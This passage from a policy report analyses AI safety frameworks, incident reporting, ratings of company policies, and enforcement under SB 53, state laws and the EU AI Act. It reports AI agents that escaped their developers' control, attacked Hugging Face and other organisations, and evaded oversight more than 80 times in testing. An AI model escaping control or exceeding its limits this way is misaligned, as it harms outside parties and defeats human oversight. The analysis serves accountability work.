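The new definition matters more than the 48-hour deadline, because a faster deadline alone would not have led to a report about the Hugging Face attack. California could borrow a definition from voluntary guidance that three federal agencies, including NIST, published in October. Hoefer reports that the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if its main cause is an attacker's prompt injection, a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent. This definition would clearly include the Hugging Face attack and probably the visa applications.

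SB 53 already provides a way to use federal guidance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that chooses this and fails to meet the federal standards violates California law. This could make voluntary guidance binding, but only for developers that opt in, so it wouldn't replace a change to the definition.

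GovAI would go further and require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. The federal guidance defines near misses as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Reports of them can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails completely. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data a developer must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent.

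A company that tests thousands of agents could report so many near misses that officials overlook the important ones. Ziosi and colleagues already list sorting incident information among California's early decisions. The state could reduce this problem by requiring a report within 48 hours only when an agent reaches an outside system or disables a control, and letting companies include less serious events in their quarterly summaries.

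The other objection is that a plaintiff or prosecutor can use a candid report to show what the company knew and when. Fear of this could lead companies to write vague reports or look less hard for incidents. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The protection should cover only the use of the report as evidence. Otherwise, a careless developer could escape responsibility for the underlying conduct by reporting it quickly.

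## Checking whether a policy is adequate and whether it is kept

An outsider judging a developer's safety policy has to find out whether the policy exists, whether it is adequate, and whether the company follows it. Outsiders can check whether a policy exists for most companies by using METR's list of published policies. Judging adequacy requires comparing the text with a standard. Compliance is the hardest to check because most of the evidence about a company's conduct stays inside the company.

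### Scoring the twelve policies

The most detailed comparison with a standard comes from SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published policies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades, so they expected low scores.

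The criteria form four groups with equal weight:

- identifying risks, including new ones, and working out how a model could lead to harm;
- analysing risks, which means saying how much risk is acceptable and what measurements would show that a model or a safeguard has passed a limit;
- treating risks through security, safeguards on use, and monitoring;
- governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision, and what the company publishes.

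A policy gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for a nearly complete treatment, and 100% for an exemplary one. Saying that the company "may consider" a measure earns less than committing to it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked that the first two had treated the companies alike. Each of the 780 scores has a published reason, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

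| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
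| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The overall score is the average of the four group scores. For Anthropic that is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or 34%.

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies whichever policy scored highest on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where it gets 75% and the median real company gets 20%. This is encouraging for a late adopter, because better governance doesn't require scientific progress. Most of the policies score 0% for having a senior executive in charge of risk (Anthropic scores 75%), and seven of the twelve score 0% on internal audit, but a new company could fix both by appointing two people.

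It could also borrow text. Amazon fills nearly three pages with its security measures, down to the encryption standards it uses. G42 scored 90% for tying security goals to levels of capability, and OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it elicits a model's full abilities. Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it tests, since it gave both a time interval and an increase in compute. (Several of these companies have since issued new versions, so the borrower should check which text the score refers to.)

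Every company lacked some of the same elements, so none could copy them from another. No company described a process for discovering kinds of risk that aren't already on its list, and none scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards on use, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

The 54% figure measures what companies have promised, which is weaker evidence than what they have done. Naver scored 90% on testing frequency because it committed to testing every three months, or whenever performance grew six-fold. Its score would be the same even if it never ran any of those tests.

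### One criterion worked through

One of the 65 criteria is whether the company states how much risk it will accept for every kind of risk it covers. It can do this by describing an unacceptable outcome, without giving a number.

Meta scored 75%. It listed the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams. xAI scored 50%. It set numerical limits for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term and explicitly set no limit for risks from misaligned models.

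Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical start-up, writes that it won't accept a model that enables a science graduate to spread a known pathogen, or one that can break into a well-defended company's network unaided. Tarn also covers loss of control in its policy but doesn't define an unacceptable outcome for it. Going by xAI's score, Tarn would get about 50%. It could probably reach 75% by defining one, such as a model copying itself onto servers that Tarn doesn't run.

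A separate criterion is whether the company states the limit as a combination of severity and probability. Tarn might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths but didn't say what probability of such harm would make it stop.

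### How far the ratings agree

The obvious alternative to a long checklist is *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposed seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F. It appeared when only four companies had published a policy, and it graded none of them, so there are no grades to compare with SaferAI's results. Stelling and colleagues expect that a policy that scores high on their criteria would also do well on broader ones such as robustness. That is doubtful because, by their own account, they check whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company that sets a clear threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model could do well on their checklist but would deserve a poor grade for robustness.

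The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers different companies and uses more kinds of evidence. The institute could therefore grade Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks, while SaferAI left both out because there was no document to score.

The ratings also disagree about companies they all cover. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. An earlier edition of the institute's index also placed Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI looked only at the text of the policies, and Meta's had more explicit threat scenarios and fewer phrases that left everything to the company's judgement. The other two also counted work such as safety research and model cards. Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's rating is too small to mean much, since a different judgement on a few criteria could reverse it.

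So the ratings are much more useful for finding what a policy lacks than for ranking companies. They also go out of date. Anthropic tied with three other companies for SaferAI's highest score on halting development, 50%, but that score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which contained the pledge to pause that Anthropic has since replaced.

None of the ratings based on documents can detect a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. This didn't affect xAI's score. The ratings would also underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it.

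### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A promise to publish something can be difficult to check, even though it should be the easiest kind because outsiders can look for the publication. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal framework under California's SB 53, illustrates this difficulty.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules and requires only that it follow them.

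OpenAI's wording is softer than Forlini's description of it. Forlini describes OpenAI as having promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, but OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also writes, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. It documents the results in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting", but it never expressly promises to publish the tier.

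The table sets the promise in each category against what OpenAI published for the three models.

| Category | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published | Whether a reader can work out the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three, which OpenAI uses for decisions | No tier, but a "critical" rating for Astra under the Preparedness Framework | Yes for Astra, because tier 3 closely matches "critical" |
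| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | No tier, but assessments under the Preparedness Framework | Probably, for chemical and biological risks, where the top two tiers match "high" and "critical" |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No tier | No |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | No tier | No |

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also pointed to its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied, in effect, that this older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

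The complaint is weak on cyber offence because OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, though under another name. It is also weak on manipulation, because OpenAI never defined tiers for it and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it.

The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control among the dangers, and a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency report. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published at least a summary. If it made no assessment, it needs to explain why one wasn't appropriate or practicable for a model it released within two months of losing control of its own agents. OpenAI could argue that other material in its system cards amounts to a summary, but it didn't identify any in its statements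 to Fortune.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cyber ability. The group said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

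According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one lacked this ability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article written from the Midas Project's side, Gallagher reports that OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If so, the exemption depended on something OpenAI could not measure well.

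A third dispute, after the Hugging Face attack in July, was over whether the escaped models had reached the "critical" cyber level, at which OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading of the policy, because they had worked unaided over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI didn't answer directly when Fortune (2026) asked.

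In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were escaping. The missing tiers don't seem to have prompted the suit, though. Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) traces it to an investigation of the attack and other cybersecurity incidents.

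The complaint shows how much a published policy can leave out. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state says that even with subpoenas it received mostly public information and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

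### Why vague wording is safer for a company

Suppose two developers release the same model without publishing a loss-of-control tier. One developer's safety policy said "we will publish a tier for every model", and the other's said "we may publish tiers where appropriate". Under SB 53, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public knows equally little about both models. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to favor vaguer commitments in the next version of its policy.

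OpenAI's documents are consistent with such an incentive. In February it had to defend its older policy by calling one sentence ambiguous, and in May it published a legal framework full of qualifications. The order of events doesn't prove that the dispute caused the wording, since OpenAI may have wanted the flexibility anyway. Gallagher sees the same incentive in Anthropic's choice to keep detailed commitments in its voluntary policy and write a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law.

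One good reply to this argument is that companies are vague because they don't know enough to be precise. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose argument Gallagher summarises and partly accepts, thinks that prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to choose the best standards. Stelling and colleagues also accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain. But uncertainty can't explain all of the vagueness, because a company doesn't need better science to say who can stop a release or on what day it will publish its results.

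The fines are also very small. At the maximum of $1 million each, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion at which Gallagher values the company. Fear of fines can hardly explain much of the drafting, though fear of an investigation, a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline might, since firm wording makes all of these more likely.

A company that can't loosen the wording of a firm promise may be tempted to make its tests less strict instead. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but the risk is probably the best argument against simply demanding firmer thresholds.

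Two cases that Gallagher describes suggest how this can happen:

- xAI's policy of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.
- Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and then that Google had done further ones.

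xAI had a numerical limit and read it narrowly, while Google had a flexible phrase and seems to have read that narrowly too. Neither style of wording protects the public if the company also decides what its words mean.

Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI proposed that California's law should require developers to monitor models during training and testing, as well as to report incidents, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Institute for Security and Technology). This is consistent with the incentive, because a company that promises more than its rivals takes on a risk they don't share, whereas a law puts the same duty on all of them.

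The sensible compromise is to commit firmly to procedures and leave room for judgements to change. Tarn can't know today what the right loss-of-control threshold will be in 2029, but it can promise to publish, on the day it releases a model, the tier it assigned in each category or the reason it assigned none. Tarn could keep that promise however the science turns out, and an outsider could check it in an afternoon. If OpenAI had made the same promise, there would have been little to argue about in September.

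### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor with access to internal records could answer questions that outsiders cannot. At OpenAI, for example, they could find out whether staff assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier but left it out of the system card, or never assigned one.

Illinois requires yearly audits starting in 2028. California passed laws in 2026 on AI auditors and verification organisations, but SB 53 still requires no audit. Federal law could override state AI laws, and Gallagher reports that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would do so without requiring independent verification in their place.

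An audit can only be as demanding as the document it checks. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. She therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as in US accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Nobody has built such a system yet, but a new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has begun working on verification methods.

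A yearly audit also comes too late for some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, after Dario Amodei called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see warning signs during training and ask about them that week. But these pledges are voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on the company for office space and system access may hesitate to embarrass it.

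Few organisations are both qualified to audit these policies and independent of the companies that write them. An accounting firm can check records and internal controls, so it could easily establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it would struggle to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability. Specialist evaluators can judge that, but the field is small and most of them have worked with the companies they would audit. METR advised Anthropic on its first policy, and SecureBio helped xAI build one of its tests. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's policy, which it ranked third. None of this suggests dishonesty, but an auditor shouldn't check rules it helped to write.

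Government institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have no clients to please, and they can get classified advice on weapons. They would make the best technical auditors for the most dangerous abilities of AI models if they had a legal right of access. Without one, they depend on the goodwill of the developers, which proved unreliable in Britain before the Seoul summit.

The arrangement most likely to work well is a joint audit, in which an accounting firm checks the records and a specialist checks the tests. The contract matters as much as the choice of auditor. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Tarn could make that promise in its first policy. It could also pay a fixed fee in advance, give the auditor the full logs, and let the auditor publish its conclusions without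 Tarn's approval, with only details that would help an attacker removed.

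## What regulators can do when a developer does not comply

A regulator can demand records that a developer does not want to share, and can seek a penalty if it finds a breach in them. An auditor or embedded evaluator sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The table covers the duties of a large developer.

| Authority | Who brings the case | What the authority can get | Maximum penalty |
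|---|---|---|---|
| California | The attorney general | Documents and answers, by subpoena | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The attorney general; a state agency for missing disclosure statements | Incident reports and, from 2028, yearly audit reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| New York, from 2027 | The attorney general; a new AI office keeps the register | Disclosure statements and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
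| European Commission | The Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal of the model from the market |

The state laws don't seem to give a company a fixed period to correct a breach and avoid the fine. The EU procedure allows more room for correction because officials can negotiate before they order anything.

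### The three states

In California, only the attorney general can sue a developer over its framework. The law allows private suits only by whistleblowers, who can win no more than court orders and attorney's fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

A case can begin with a tip. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) asks anyone who knows of cybersecurity incidents like OpenAI's to contact the office. The attorney general can then serve a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or answer questions. Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI around the end of September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November.

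California's attorney general got little from a subpoena to OpenAI and now accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to working with his office. If a company answers a subpoena narrowly, the attorney general has to go to court to get the rest, which takes time.

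Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on older laws that apply to any business. These laws let him seek more than fines, and he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also requesting fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant (IBTimes UK). If a court counted 80 violations, one for each time OpenAI is said to have lost control of its agents, the fines for the two named defendants would total $400,000. If it instead counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the total would be $500 million.

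A developer too small for SB 53's full duties could also face this kind of suit. Having no safety policy wouldn't protect it from a nuisance claim, although a company that has made no promises about safety is harder to accuse of misleading people.

The Illinois attorney general will have sole power to enforce most of the state's act. The grounds for enforcement include failing to publish a required document, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, skipping an audit, and departing from the company's own framework. Three violations could cost a company $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the next two), compared with $3 million in California. The act protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

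From 2028, developers in Illinois must also send the attorney general a redacted report of each yearly audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to the National Law Review. The state can therefore learn of a breach without waiting for a journalist or a whistleblower. A missing disclosure statement costs a developer only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, but operating without one is also unlawful.

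New York has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The register may be the office's most useful tool against a late adopter. If a company that obviously qualifies is missing from it in January, officials can ask why without first judging the company's safety tests.

### From a request to a fine in the EU

The European Commission can now evaluate a model even before its release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A full case would run roughly as follows:

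1. The AI Office learns of a possible breach. It has set up one channel for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a third for companies that build on someone else's model. The act also lets a panel of independent scientists send it a formal alert.
2. It sends a request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.
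3. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
4. The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before this, the AI Office can open a dialogue in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.
5. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, hears its reply and decides on a fine. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

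The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model, regardless of its safety policy. So the conduct Bonta alleges in California could be enough for a fine in Europe.

The Commission has drafted more detailed rules that would normally give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If a company broke the rules in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it. Taking one of those steps in January 2030 would move the deadline to January 2035, and later steps could move it to March 2037 at the latest. The draft would also let a model's developer see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

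### How much a fine would weigh

The table compares single fines with the revenue of three hypothetical developers. The smallest is at the threshold for a large developer, and the second has Tarn's revenue for 2027.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share | $3 million as a share | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | $15 million |
| $700 million | 0.14% | 0.43% | $21 million |
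| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.015% | $600 million |

The largest of these companies earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to match one maximum European fine. The gap is much narrower for the smallest company, though the €15 million alternative raises its European maximum slightly when a euro is worth more than a dollar.

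These are ceilings, and the Commission would have to set any fine in proportion to the breach. It has imposed large fines on American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than any fine. If the $20 billion company made a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would earn about $333 million a month there, so two months off the market would cost it more than the maximum fine. The Commission is unlikely to order a withdrawal over a badly written policy, but its power to do so makes its demands for better safeguards credible.

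### Signing the Code, signing part of it or refusing

EU law requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. These duties apply even to developers that do not sign the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Choice | Developers | How the developer shows that it complies |
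|---|---|---|
| Sign all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others | By following the Code |
| Sign only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | By following that chapter, and by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Refuse | Meta | By other means for every duty |

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter. Both choices are lawful, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

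The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. They also warn that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could offer its Advanced AI Scaling Framework as evidence, but it would have to show how the document meets each duty in the act, including for risks that the framework treats differently from the Code. A signatory starts from a text that the Commission has already accepted as adequate, so for a late adopter with few lawyers, signing at least the safety chapter is probably less work.

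Signing the Code doesn't give a company immunity. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance and doesn't replace the law. Signing also doesn't guarantee that the public will see a company's policy. Mistral has signed, but METR's December 2025 list included no policy from it. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a framework, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

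The Commission said that during the first year, before it could fine anyone, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who saw this period from the providers' side because his firm represents them, calls the supervision "very cooperative". He takes the requests for information that followed as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare.

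### The enforcement record to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. In some, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office.

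Arab48 says the replies from the 30-odd companies were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right, so the figure shouldn't be taken as the number of developers whose safety policies are in doubt. It does suggest that talking to the office early helps, since the companies that had done so weren't in the larger group.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. Several news outlets called this an investigation. In December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

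Any such case will have to deal with an objection about the act's scope. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already raising it in October, with some saying that the act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official responded in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules don't apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

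Oddly, that answer would mean a company had no duty under the act to keep a model contained until the model had escaped. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to explain why the act's exemption for research doesn't protect the companies. Both companies have signed the Code, which should help the Commission's case because the Code's safety chapter covers risks throughout a model's development.

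On the public record, no authority had fined a developer over its safety policy by December 2026, or opened a formal case over one specifically under SB 53 or the AI Act. California's suit against OpenAI comes closest, because it alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The Midas Project's complaints about missing safeguards and risk tiers haven't led to any announced case. The record is short partly because the laws are new, and those of New York and Illinois aren't yet in force.

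### Companies abroad and downloadable models

A state can apply its law to a foreign developer whose model its residents use, but collecting a fine can be harder. If the developer has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, the state's attorney general may have to ask a foreign court to enforce an American judgment, and many foreign courts would refuse to enforce a penalty.

The EU is in a somewhat better position because the act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Arab48 reported that the August requests also went to Chinese companies. If a foreign company ignores the Commission, officials can still restrict its paid service, and its European customers and partners have their own reasons to obey.

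Downloadable models are harder to control because an order to withdraw one wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. The Commission could still issue such an order, since publishing under an open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the safety duties. Regulators therefore have the most influence over an open-weight model before its release, which is also when the argument about the act's reach matters most.

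### Small staffs

To judge a safety policy, regulators need people who understand dangerous-capability tests, and governments have few such people. Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, can call on a panel of 60 experts, and is building secure environments where it can test models itself.

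Regulators compete with AI developers for the same people. Of those who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

California also has money at stake. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so the money hasn't stopped enforcement, but it is a reason to want more than one regulator.

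### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. According to Mondaq, the order includes instructions to the Federal Communications Commission. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and to do that the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid rule from a federal agency, or a court ruling. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

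The three state laws require nearly the same framework, and OpenAI itself has said that they are starting to form a de facto national one. This weakens the argument for overriding the states, which is that AI is a national industry and companies shouldn't have to satisfy fifty legislatures. The attorneys general also want a national law, and in September Bonta and a bipartisan group of his colleagues asked Congress to regulate large AI developers.

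The disagreement is mainly about what would replace the state laws. On 29 September six company leaders signed a voluntary White House accord promising "robust internal controls" (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). If Congress overrode the state laws and left only an accord like this, no American official could fine a company for ignoring its own safety policy. When Illinois passed its act in July, Mondaq considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term. A developer would be unwise to delay its framework in the hope that Congress will make it unnecessary.

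The administration also objects to European enforcement. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tension between the US and the EU.

### The free-speech suit against AB 2013

The other threat to the state laws is a lawsuit against a different law, California's AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to strike down AB 2013 on 29 December 2025.

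The company makes three arguments:

- the law forces it to speak, and discriminates against its viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment;
- by making it reveal trade secrets, the law destroys its property;
- the law is so vague that it is unconstitutional.

On trade secrets, xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). California replies that consumers need accurate information to decide which products to buy.

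The free-speech argument is the one that threatens safety policies, because SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois also require companies to publish information. Much depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which a state must show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling need. California wants the rational basis test, which requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. In the latest ruling on record, the trial court chose an intermediate standard and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. SpaceXAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

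The disclosure laws could suffer even if California wins. If the appeal court keeps the intermediate standard, other companies will have better grounds to sue, and judges may suspend new laws while they hear the cases. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California with almost 30 co-signatories, expects the courts to side with the state. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of those co-signatories, also thinks SpaceXAI will probably lose. Neither group is neutral, but the trial court's refusal is some evidence that they are right.

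A requirement to publish a frontier AI framework might be easier or harder to defend in court than a requirement to publish a summary of training data. The state has a stronger reason to require the framework, since preventing mass deaths matters more than informing consumers. But a data summary is mostly fact, whereas a framework contains the company's own judgements about which risks are serious and what to do about them. A company could argue that the state has no right to make it publish its opinions. A court that accepted this argument might strike down the duty to publish a framework but leave the requirement for confidential incident reports in place.

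SpaceXAI hasn't brought that challenge. It published a framework under SB 53 in the same month that it sued over AB 2013, and in Europe it signed the safety chapter but rejected the one on copyright. It seems to object to disclosing training data, but a broad ruling in its favour would help any developer that doesn't want to publish a safety policy. The First Amendment doesn't bind the EU, so the AI Office would still receive full frameworks from the Code's signatories, but the public would see only whatever summaries the companies had to publish there.

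## How companies have been moved to publish without a legal order

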